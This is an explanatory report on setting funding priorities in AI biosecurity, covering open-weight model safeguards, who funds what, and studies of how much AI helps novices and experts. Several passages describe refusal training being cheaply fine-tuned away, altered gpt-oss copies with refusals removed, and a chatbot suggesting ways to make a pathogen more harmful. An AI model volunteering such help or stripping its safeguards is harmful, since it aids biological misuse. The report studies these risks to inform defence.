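# Setting priorities in AI biosecurity when threats are uncertain and progress is hard to measure

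## What has to be decided?

AI biosecurity deals with the risk that AI will make it easier to cause mass harm with a virus, a bacterium or a toxin. Some people working to prevent this build protections into AI models. Others check orders for synthetic DNA, restrict access to sensitive software and data, watch for outbreaks, or prepare vaccines and protective equipment. Funders and researchers have to choose among these, because money or time spent on one can't be spent on another.

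To be worth choosing, a line of work therefore has to do more good than the next-best use of the same money or years. The decision is about the next dollar and the next researcher, not the field as a whole, so a funder can value a line of work and still think the next grant should go elsewhere.

That grant could fund open-weight safeguards, which are protections built into AI models that anyone can download and alter. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay published on Substack in spring 2026 and reposted by the Effective Altruism Forum's team, asks whether such safeguards are a sensible way to reduce biological risk. Its author, who had been working with a mentor at ERA, a research fellowship with a track on AI and biosecurity, describes a field in which "threat models are often unclear, and progress is hard to measure". The essay recommends a primer by the author's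 colleague Sophie Kim, *The Open-Weight Problem* (2026).

### What publishing the weights changes

A current AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program gives the model examples, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error slightly. After enough repetitions, the weights hold everything the model can do. Its knowledge of chemistry, for example, comes from this process, and developers can't delete a piece of it the way they would delete a row from a spreadsheet. Further training on a smaller set of new examples, called fine-tuning, changes the weights again.

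With a closed-weight model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, the file stays on the company's servers, and users send requests and get responses. *The Open-Weight Problem* notes that the company can therefore see what people ask, flag suspicious patterns, and put filters around the model, and that users cannot retrain the model to remove its protections. The company can also close an account or change the model for everyone overnight.

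An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model privately, without a company logging its use. Users can leave off any filter the developer wrote to sit outside the model, because it is a separate program. They can also fine-tune the model on whatever they like, including specialist biological literature. The developer cannot take the release back, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight AI, makes this central to its case that present governance is not ready for these models.

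OpenAI delayed the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. Its staff fine-tuned the model towards malicious tasks to find out how dangerous an altered copy could become. They concluded that it did not pose "substantially" greater danger than models already in circulation, and OpenAI released it. Hundreds of altered versions with the refusals removed have since appeared, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, and OpenAI cannot recall them.

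The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses "safeguard" to mean any measure that prevents the misuse of a model. For a closed model, that can be a filter, a monitoring team or a rule about who gets an account. For an open-weight model, the only safeguards included in the download are those built into its weights. The most common kind is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests after it has already learned the dangerous material. Kim calls this a thin behavioural layer because it changes what the model does with its knowledge but doesn't remove the knowledge. With pretraining data filtering, the developer removes the dangerous material before training, so the model never learns it. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much further training or modification it can withstand before the blocked capability comes back.

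The 2026 essay compares the task to building a clock, giving it to a stranger with a toolkit, and hoping the stranger can't make the hands point to one particular number. Refusal training has mostly failed at this task. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the policy institute RAND, tested several open-weight models with her team. They found that the models' capabilities were comparable to those of the leading models and that removing the refusals was trivial and cheap.

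Guerra adds two qualifications. The first is that users also find ways around the protections on closed models, though the developer still has a chance to notice and respond. The second is that open weights support open research and let organisations run their own systems without depending on another company. A funder who concludes that open-weight safeguards do not work therefore has to weigh the loss of these benefits before favouring an end to publishing model weights.

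### Text models and biological models

Most public discussion concerns large language models, which learn from text by predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Biological AI models learn from DNA, RNA or protein data instead. The 2026 essay's recurring example is Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and was trained on data from more than 128,000 species. It works much like a language model, but predicts the next nucleotide, the chemical "letter" of a genetic sequence.

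A language model could contribute to harm by spreading existing expertise to people who lack it, because it can explain, plan and troubleshoot. A biological model can propose new sequences, which could help an already capable group make something more dangerous than it otherwise could. In September 2025 researchers used Evo 2 to design a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. They made it in the laboratory, and it infected *E. coli* with higher fitness than an existing phage. The essay calls this the first AI-generated pathogen to outperform a natural one, which is fair if "pathogen" includes viruses that infect only bacteria. Bacteriophages do not infect people, so the result is much stronger evidence that these models can produce working viruses than that they can produce ones that could cause a human pandemic.

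Safeguards for biological models are also at an earlier stage. According to the essay, most of these models are open and few have any protection. Developers who do protect genomic language models (models trained on genetic sequences, like Evo 2) usually leave viral genomes out of the training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* describes this as the default, adopted before anyone knew how well it would survive deliberate fine-tuning.

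Not every biological tool is dangerous. Many classify, interpret or check data, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) largely sets those aside to focus on tools that contribute to design, engineering and experimental planning. The brief also covers AI agents, which are language models that can plan, use other software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent may be able to operate a biological design tool for a user who could not have run it alone.

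### From intention to release

Guerra says that getting information from a model is one small step in a long process. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, design, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon, and release it, facing technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. AI matters at a given step to the extent that it provides uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. If a search engine and a textbook would have served as well, the uplift is zero, even if the model's answer looks alarming.

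The main families of intervention act at different points on that route.

| Stage | What an attacker needs | Interventions that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | A motive, and some confidence of success | Deterrence, through rapid response and attribution (tracing an attack to its source) |
| Information and planning | Knowledge, and help when things go wrong | Safeguards in open-weight and closed models; managed access; standards for releasing models |
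| Design | Specialised software and biological data | Safeguards in biological AI models; managed access to tools and data |
| Materials | Synthetic DNA or RNA, and other supplies | Synthesis screening |
| Building and testing | A laboratory, equipment and trained people | Controls on laboratories and equipment; monitoring for signs of misuse |
| Release and spread | A means of release, and a population without protection | Early detection of outbreaks; countermeasures such as vaccines and protective equipment |

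Managed access means giving sensitive models, tools or data only to verified users. Guerra points to human genome data, where managed access already protects privacy without shutting out legitimate researchers. Synthesis screening means that companies selling custom DNA or RNA check both the sequence and the customer before filling an order.

Open-weight safeguards appear only in the information and design rows. The rows below them cover physical steps that an attacker must complete with any AI model or none. For that reason, *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a forum post, starts its minimum strategy with interventions on the physical pathway. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, still counts laboratories, trained personnel, specialised equipment and synthesis providers as obstacles to misuse, but judges that they are weakening, partly because some DNA vendors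 do not screen.

Guerra recommends adding friction everywhere. Her team's strategy combines managing information, keeping materials out of the wrong hands, detecting misuse early, and responding and identifying those responsible fast enough to deter misuse. She doesn't expect any single measure to stop every threat, which seems right. But her advice is about the whole portfolio, so a funder could accept all of it and still not know where to spend the next million.

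To get further, the funder has to look at each option's theory of change, the chain of steps by which the work is supposed to reduce harm. For an open-weight safeguard, the steps are roughly as follows.

1. A developer adopts the safeguard before publishing a model.
2. Somebody with bad intentions downloads the model and finds that it does not help.
3. Restoring the missing capability would take more money, skill or time than that person has.
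4. No equally capable model without the safeguard is available.
5. The attacker gives up, or loses enough time for other defences to arrive.

The fourth step is easy to overlook and doesn't depend on any laboratory result. Even an excellent safeguard in one model achieves little if a rival publishes a comparable model without it. The chain for synthesis screening is shorter: the attacker needs genetic material, the provider checks the order, and the provider refuses it or alerts somebody. This chain fails at a different point, when a provider doesn't check the order.

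### Two difficulties

A threat model describes who might attack, with what means and by what steps, and where AI would help. People in this field have very different threat models. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries that many people would kill on a huge scale if it were easy, and that sooner or later one of them will get the means. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* sets out his warning and the thin evidence for it. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that AI might help even a state like Russia build something worse than anything yet seen.

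An open-weight safeguard that costs a few thousand dollars to undo might be decisive against Amodei's lone attacker but would make almost no difference against a state programme. Guerra likewise says that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but will not slow a sophisticated state. The safeguard's value therefore depends on a judgement about attackers, which nobody can check against a record of AI-enabled biological attacks because, as Transformer notes, there have been none. Some practitioners doubt that AI will much improve any attacker's chances soon. Abi Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, reports from interviews with people who have spent decades in laboratories that biological weapons are hard to make, and that near-term AI may change this less than the headlines suggest.

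Progress is hard to measure even when people agree on which attacker to worry about. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, had a productive 2025 by ordinary standards. Its virology test came up throughout a congressional hearing on AI and biology, and it supplied AI laboratories with datasets and lists of dangerous topics for filtering training data. Yet SecureBio wrote in its review of the year that it is an open question how test scores translate into changes in real-world risk. These scores are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome that matters. Researchers use proxies because they can't measure the outcome directly. Guerra describes testing the whole pathway as really hard and says that her field relies on snapshots instead. Funders can't judge progress by counting attacks either, because a decade without one would be equally consistent with safeguards that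 worked and with nobody having intended to attack.

### The essay's answer

The 2026 essay concludes that open-weight safeguards look like a poor way to reduce biological risk, because current ones are too easy to undo and the cost and skill needed to train a comparable model from scratch keep falling. It adds that the work could still be worthwhile if tamper resistance increases steeply enough with model size, or if someone finds a safeguard that does not rely on making fine-tuning expensive or difficult. Otherwise, according to the essay, the field may need to change course.

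The essay's author acknowledges that the calculations behind this rest on rough figures for computing costs. A short time earlier, Kim had read much the same research very differently. She too thought existing safeguards were trivially easy to get around, but she saw promise in two methods that change what a model learns in the first place: pretraining data filtering, and alignment pretraining, which gives the model more texts in which AI behaves well. She concluded that the field was severely understudied and needed more money. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a neglected field can still be a poor use of money. Kim's case is that few people have tried, while the essay's author argues that even success could achieve only so much, however many people try.

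The essay also addresses only part of the funder's problem. It examines one option, open-weight safeguards, and leaves proposals for a new strategy to later posts. If its argument is right, these safeguards are worth less than their supporters hoped, but the funder would still need separate evidence on whether DNA screening or outbreak detection is worth more per dollar.

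## Where do the money and the people go now?

The effect of the next grant depends partly on what other funders already pay for. Nobody publishes a budget for AI biosecurity as a whole, so readers have to piece together the current allocation from grant lists, government announcements and company statements. These sources mostly list promised funding, and each funder divides the field differently. Still, most of the new money with a clear biological purpose is for detecting outbreaks and preparing to respond to them. Outsiders can trace very little of it to open-weight safeguards from the way funders label it.

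### Private funders

Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, called for biosecurity proposals in spring 2026 and said it expected to direct more than $100 million in grants that year. Its biosecurity team worries that AI could help people seeking new biological weapons, and that AI systems might use biotechnology in harmful ways. It also fears accidents by well-meaning scientists, such as creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. The team says it wants to "spend more and spend faster" because of these risks.

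The $100 million covers a wide range of work. A listing of the call, *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity*, gives the categories as transmission suppression, technical safeguards and governance, policy and advocacy, and field-building. Transmission suppression means stopping people from breathing in pathogens. Coefficient Giving has already supported ProEquip, which works on stockpiling respirators and similar equipment for critical workers, and Blueprint Biosecurity, whose work includes developing air disinfection. A project on open-weight safeguards would fit best under technical safeguards and governance, where it would compete with all other proposals to make AI or biotechnology less risky.

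Older grants vary widely in size. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"* lists $6.53 million to the Council on Strategic Risks for fellowships, policy work and running costs (November 2024), $4.6 million to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (January 2025) and $3.43 million for SecureBio's outbreak-detection project (February 2025). Good Ventures is a foundation that funds much of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* includes a $7,500 grant for a networking event. Biosecurity is a modest part of this funder's giving. Otis Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts its 2026 commitment to global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell at $1 billion, roughly ten times the biosecurity figure.

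Funding from Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, is harder to estimate because it also advises other donors. Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant* records one such donor giving $1,076,000 to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security for research and advocacy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes a laboratory study that the Forum is funding jointly with Sentinel Bio. The Forum has separately funded a set of about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats. Both projects aim to improve understanding of the risk, and neither is itself a safeguard.

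The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds 26 percent of OpenAI, may soon outspend all of these. Its stake is worth around $130 billion, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It plans to invest at least $1 billion in 2026 and has pledged $25 billion over time to health and "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for AI's risks. It disbursed only about $7.6 million in 2024, so almost all of this money has yet to be spent.

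Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads the foundation's resilience programme, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation is finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. The grants cover biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, but he doesn't say how much goes to each. For biology, he favours measures that work regardless of the pathogen, such as protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and early detection.

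SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* gives some detail on one biological grant, $17.2 million from the foundation to speed up a system that looks for unfamiliar genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio wants to get usable results three days after sampling instead of fourteen, and to take swabs in three more cities. The grant's terms restrict the money to detection, so it can't pay for SecureBio's testing of AI models. This limits a conflict of interest, since SecureBio tests OpenAI's models.

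OpenAI the company spends separately. Scientific American reported that it committed $1 million in total to a round of grants on the misuse of AI for biological weapons, and that the Nuclear Threat Initiative was among the recipients. OpenAI also invests in start-ups. Code Mastery Centre's *OpenAI leads $15M investment in AI biosecurity startup* (2025), which relays Reuters reporting, says it led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, which looks for biological vulnerabilities and designs countermeasures. OpenAI had earlier backed Valthos, a biosecurity software company that raised $30 million. Investors in start-ups hope to make a profit, so these sums are a poor guide to what OpenAI would give away.

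Google DeepMind launched a programme in July 2026 to improve pathogen surveillance, vaccine design and outbreak response. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports more than 15 partnerships over the preceding year. The number of partnerships doesn't indicate the budget, because one might be a large research contract and another a free account.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab and other public money

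In October 2026 the UK government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which it calls the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted the government's description. The public contribution is £100 million, or about $134 million at the rate in Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. Two companies have committed up to £200 million more:

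- OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models.
- Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, model access and dedicated technical support.

Google DeepMind will collaborate on research but has said only that it will "look to provide" access to its models. Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will contribute models and expertise.

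The lab will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee. The government compares the lab to the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced AI models, and wants it to have enough autonomy to move as fast as a company. It will work with the national agencies for human health, animal and plant health, and defence science. It will also work with the medicines regulator on how to regulate AI-designed drugs. The government hopes philanthropists will add money later.

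The lab's mission is to understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Its first phase covers only the early detection of emerging threats and the faster development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. Nothing in that phase concerns protections inside AI models, open or closed. The word "prevent" leaves room for such work later, but the lab's £300 million can't yet be counted as funding for tamper resistance research.

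The same package included another £65 million for biological surveillance and countermeasures and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Both sums are small compared with general spending on disease. The UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* describes a billion-pound investment, announced in 2025, that covers natural and accidental outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. In October 2026 the government and its research funders also put over £54 million into 18 projects on subjects including livestock vaccines and antibiotic resistance, according to the Science and Technology Facilities Council's *UK government and UKRI invest £54m to tackle biosecurity threats*. Internationally, The Pandemic Fund (2026) allocated $499.6 million to 20 preparedness projects in a single round.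 Much of this general spending would also help against an engineered pandemic, though AI is not the reason for it.

The available evidence on the United States covers staff and rules more than budgets. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises a Washington Post report that the administration's biodefence team has dwindled and that its new safeguards are late. A later edition lists a report in *Science* that biosecurity experts gave tempered praise to new federal rules for ordering synthetic DNA. Such rules can make companies spend a lot on compliance, but that spending does not appear in a list of grants.

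### Why credits are not cash

Headlines that add the £100 million and the £200 million together count a pound of credit as equal to a pound of cash. Credit is worth less to the lab than cash in most respects, though it may be worth more in one.

A credit is a voucher for the issuer's own services. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* notes that the lab must spend the companies' credits on their AI models. It can't use them to hire a virologist or rent a laboratory. Credits like these would meet only some of the needs of SecureBio's detection work. Its laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but has run well below that because of the cost of consumables, including flow cells, the disposable parts in which a sequencing machine reads genetic material. SecureBio hopes to work faster, mostly through better sample transport, automated preparation and reorganised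 data systems. Model credits might help with the data systems, but they would not pay for flow cells.

The credits' face value can also exceed what the lab would have chosen to spend on AI models. Suppose that, with an extra £200 million in cash, it would have spent £40 million on models and the rest on staff and equipment. The other £160 million of credits would then pay for model use that the lab wants less than the staff and equipment. The credits probably also cost the companies less than their face value, because running a model they have already trained usually costs them less than the price they charge. "Up to" sets a ceiling, so the companies could end up contributing much less.

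Moulange argues in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that researchers often announce that a tool will speed up vaccine development without checking whether vaccine developers need it, whether it beats what they already use, or whether it fits into their work. He wants funders to involve the intended users early and to run randomised trials of how much AI helps expert defenders, like the trials that measure how much it helps novices.

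Moulange also makes the best case for the credits. He complains that many people working on pandemic preparedness have worse access to advanced AI than ordinary paying customers, and that academic grants rarely cover much computing. Some of the most useful models are not on open sale. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, is available only to vetted users, and OpenAI's contribution to the UK lab will run through Rosalind Biodefense, a programme that sponsors such access. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, describes one track for outside developers and another for government partners in the United States and allied countries. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, early users include a national laboratory, a vaccine coalition and two groups that use the model for DNA screening. A lab might not be able to buy this access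 with cash alone. Whether the access leads to better detection or faster vaccines will depend on the £100 million that can pay people.

### What goes to open-weight safeguards

No public total exists for spending on open-weight safeguards, and the records aren't sufficient for even a rough estimate. The AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, have worked together on filtering pretraining data, but they haven't published a separate budget for that work. The institute's extra £120 million is for testing and research across all the risks of advanced AI.

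Its largest relevant grant scheme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. Granted AI, a company that helps people find grants, puts the scheme's budget at £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries. A proposal on tamper resistance might qualify, but so would many proposals that have nothing to do with biology or open weights. The relevant spending is therefore far less than £27 million and may be zero.

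Company spending is the other large unknown. The cost of OpenAI's safety tests on gpt-oss, for example, is included in a development budget, as are the costs of filtering training data and teaching a model to refuse.

This gap affects the 2026 essay's argument against open-weight safeguards. Its author claims that far more money goes into making AI training cheaper than into these safeguards, but adds in a note that this is not a formal estimate. The claim is plausible because every AI developer has a commercial reason to cut its training costs, and few have a comparable reason to pay for tamper resistance. But nobody can calculate the ratio while one of the two sums is unknown.

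A small budget doesn't prove that funders have judged the work unpromising. A few researchers with rented computers can study data filtering, while a detection network needs laboratories, couriers and sequencing machines every week. Detection would receive more money even if funders thought the two equally promising.

### People

Figures for staff are harder to find than figures for budgets, but there are signs that some kinds of work lack people more than money. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that suitable interventions exist but lack teams to research, prioritise and deploy them. They write for BlueDot Impact, which trains people to enter such fields and so has an interest in this conclusion. Coefficient Giving has less reason to exaggerate, and it writes in its call for proposals that people with exciting ideas are often too slow to ask for money. It also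 pays individuals to move into biosecurity from other careers.

The Alignment Project, by contrast, received more than 800 applications for its first round. The number of applications is a weak measure of talent, but it suggests that researchers respond when a large funder advertises a well-defined call.

New money also moves experienced people between organisations. Observer reports that the OpenAI Foundation chose Jacob Trefethen, a former managing director at Coefficient Giving, to run its life sciences programme. An appointment like this makes one funder more capable without adding anyone to the field, at least at first.

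### The figures side by side

The table groups the main published sums by the kind of work they pay for.

| Kind of work | Published figures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight safeguards | No total | None |
| AI testing and safety in general | £120m extra for the AI Security Institute; £27m for the Alignment Project | Eastern Eye; Granted AI |
| Managed access | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind; no sum | The Decoder |
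| Synthesis screening | No total; two screening groups have sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind | The Decoder |
| Early detection | $17.2m and $3.43m to SecureBio | SecureBio; Good Ventures |
| Detection and countermeasures together | UK AI Biosecurity Lab: £100m in public money, up to £200m mostly in credits and access; a separate £65m | The St. Kitts Nevis Observer; Eastern Eye |
| Countermeasures alone | $15m investment round for Red Queen Bio | Code Mastery Centre |
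| Policy and field-building | $6.53m, $4.6m and $1.08m to three organisations | Good Ventures; Longterm Wiki |
| Several kinds, not divided | Over $100m from Coefficient Giving in 2026; over $130m from the OpenAI Foundation, partly for non-biological work | Coefficient Giving; Zaremba |
| General preparedness, not specific to AI | £1bn for UK centres; $499.6m from the Pandemic Fund; £54m for UK research | UK government; The Pandemic Fund; Science and Technology Facilities Council |

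The rows don't add up to a meaningful total. Some amounts cover one year, while others have no stated end date. Some may also overlap. SecureBio's $17.2 million could be part of the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million, and OpenAI's credits for the UK lab come through the same programme that appears under managed access. The rows also mix grants with investments. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) shows that Coefficient Giving has its own investments in these fields, which its grant totals don't include.

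The public figures exclude all staff time and most of what companies spend internally. This matters most for the first row, because only developers can build a safeguard into a model before publishing it. The figures don't show whether developers spend more on this than all grantmakers combined or almost nothing.

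## Which attackers and attacks should the work be aimed at?

Whether open-weight safeguards deserve more money depends first on who might attack and how AI would help them, which spending figures don't show. Three kinds of attacker come up repeatedly in the research: a novice who gets instructions from a text model, a skilled group that uses biological AI models to design something new, and a state with a weapons programme.

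AI could lower the skill an attack requires or raise the worst harm an attack could do. Expected annual harm is roughly the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the deaths from a success. Lower skill requirements raise the first two numbers, and better designs raise the third. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy had a threshold for each problem. The lower one covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon, and the higher one covered models that could speed up weapons research.

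The distinction matters for open-weight safeguards because the people who need the most help from AI are usually the least able to remove a safeguard themselves.

| Attacker | What AI could add | Main barriers that remain | Would an open-weight safeguard matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a text model | Instructions, planning, troubleshooting | Hands-on skill, materials, lasting motive | Yes, if nobody else publishes an unprotected copy |
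| Skilled group with biological AI models | New designs, help with unfamiliar software | Materials, testing, finding skilled people who are willing | Sometimes, mainly if the group is weak in computing |
| State programme | Faster research, possibly worse weapons | Fear of retaliation and of infecting its own population | Hardly at all |

### A novice with a text model

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four early studies and found little support for the fear that chatbots would turn amateurs into bioterrorists. In the first, small groups of students used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that the models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but the study had no comparison group using only the internet. A RAND exercise with 45 people and an OpenAI study with 100 did include such a group, and neither found a statistically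 significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but didn't give enough detail for outsiders to judge the claim.

Peppin and colleagues, like Guerra, object that planning is only an early step. They cite an estimate that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials that the later steps require. They want researchers to study the whole chain from intention to release. Some of the review team worked at Cohere and Mistral, which publish model weights, but the gaps they identify in the early studies are real. They are less convincing when they infer from those studies that the risk is low. A small study can easily miss a real effect, and most of these studies tested models from 2023 or early 2024.

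Newer models help novices a great deal on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no biology experience problems from eight difficult test sets. Ten participants without a science background alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks under just one of these conditions. Overall, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models' safeguards don't seem to have hindered participants much, since 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

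The multiplier sounds more alarming than the scores behind it. One of the sets was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the average score as 28% for novices with AI and 22% for leading virologists. The virologists had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to them. Models working alone often beat the novices they were helping, so many participants would have scored higher by copying the model's answer.

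Answering questions about an experiment is very different from doing one. The best evidence on hands-on work comes from a trial that Active Site, a nonprofit, ran in a Massachusetts laboratory in summer 2025. In the trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks modelled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave participants a goal for each task and an equipped laboratory, but no protocol and no teaching beyond safety training and an introduction to AI models.

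The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) switched off. The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to how much an equally capable open-weight model might help a novice after someone has removed its protections.

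The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The difference was not statistically significant.

The AI group did better on parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers pooled the evidence from all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modest reduction in success, no effect, and an improvement large enough to worry about.

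In the participants' chat logs, the models readily gave step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. This may explain why the help was so uneven. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

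### What the null result leaves open

Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent in eight weeks, but it provides very little evidence about whether they made a small minority somewhat more likely to succeed, which is what matters for terrorism.

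The result still surprised forecasters and experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 of them to predict it. Their median guesses were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The survey was small, but it is a reason for caution when an expert judges the danger by how impressive a model's answers look.

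Learning the result changed their views on the wider risk only a little. Among the 65 people who answered again, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also expected AI to help more over time. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. It may also have understated how useful AI could be. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. A determined attacker could also spend much longer than eight weeks learning to use the models well.

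The models have since improved. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many older biology tests can no longer distinguish between leading models. Recent gains were concentrated in the harder tasks, which in theory have more bearing on real-world risk. The trial can't show whether those gains carry over to the laboratory. A repeat would be cheap by the standards of this field. The first trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. One of METR's staff worked on the trial. SecureBio's $17.2 million detection grant would pay for about nine trials at that price.

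METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers use before each release. If a trial reveals a danger, the developer of a closed model can then tighten its safeguards. METR notes that the plan does not work for irreversible releases, such as open-weight releases.

The lag between closed and open models makes this harder. Active Site's trial took nearly eight months from its start in late June 2025 to the release of its results in mid-February 2026. If open models match closed ones in less time than that, people can download an equivalent before anyone knows how much the closed model helps a novice. Guerra's team at RAND compared open and leading models, and their results suggest the lag is short but don't give it in months. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to choose their safeguards on weaker evidence than developers of closed ones.

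### Replies to the sceptics

A 2025 RAND report, quoted in Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*, took nearly the opposite view to Peppin and colleagues. It concluded that models released in 2024 "can meaningfully contribute to biological weapons development", including by guiding people without expertise. Futurism also reports that an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford biosecurity expert, to test a chatbot. The chatbot suggested ways to make a pathogen more harmful that he hadn't thought to ask about, and he found the company's later fixes insufficient.

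Alex Sanderford, who works on safety policy at Anthropic, replied that plausible-sounding text is very different from what someone would need to act. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, but the laboratory trial supports it, at least for novices and for the models of that time. Relman could tell which of the chatbot's ideas were sound, but the trial's participants often couldn't and lost time on wrong answers.

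In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic nevertheless all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. That is a much weaker finding than showing that the models would help, and it's easy to lose the difference in a headline. A company reaches this point when its models no longer fail any of the tests it uses to show that they lack this ability. This is a good reason to add protections but a poor basis for estimating how many attacks will follow.

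On balance, the evidence suggests that mid-2025 models help novices modestly, while the effect of later models is uncertain. Open-weight safeguards look best suited to stopping novices, who know little about AI and may give up after a few refusals. But novices can use a model whose safeguards someone else has removed. Anyone with the skill can do this once and upload the altered model, as people did with gpt-oss. The safeguards therefore have to withstand the most capable person willing to publish the result, who may have no interest in biology.

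### A skilled group with biological AI models

AI might help trained biologists more than novices. Experts need less basic instruction and are better at spotting wrong answers, so they can use its good suggestions and discard the rest. Anthropic's tests offer some support for this. In 2025 it reported that PhD-level biologists did 1.97 times as well on a virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with only the internet. In a similar 2026 comparison for Claude Mythos Preview, experts without AI earned 0.37 of the available marks and experts with it earned 0.64, though even the best of their plans was not fully workable.

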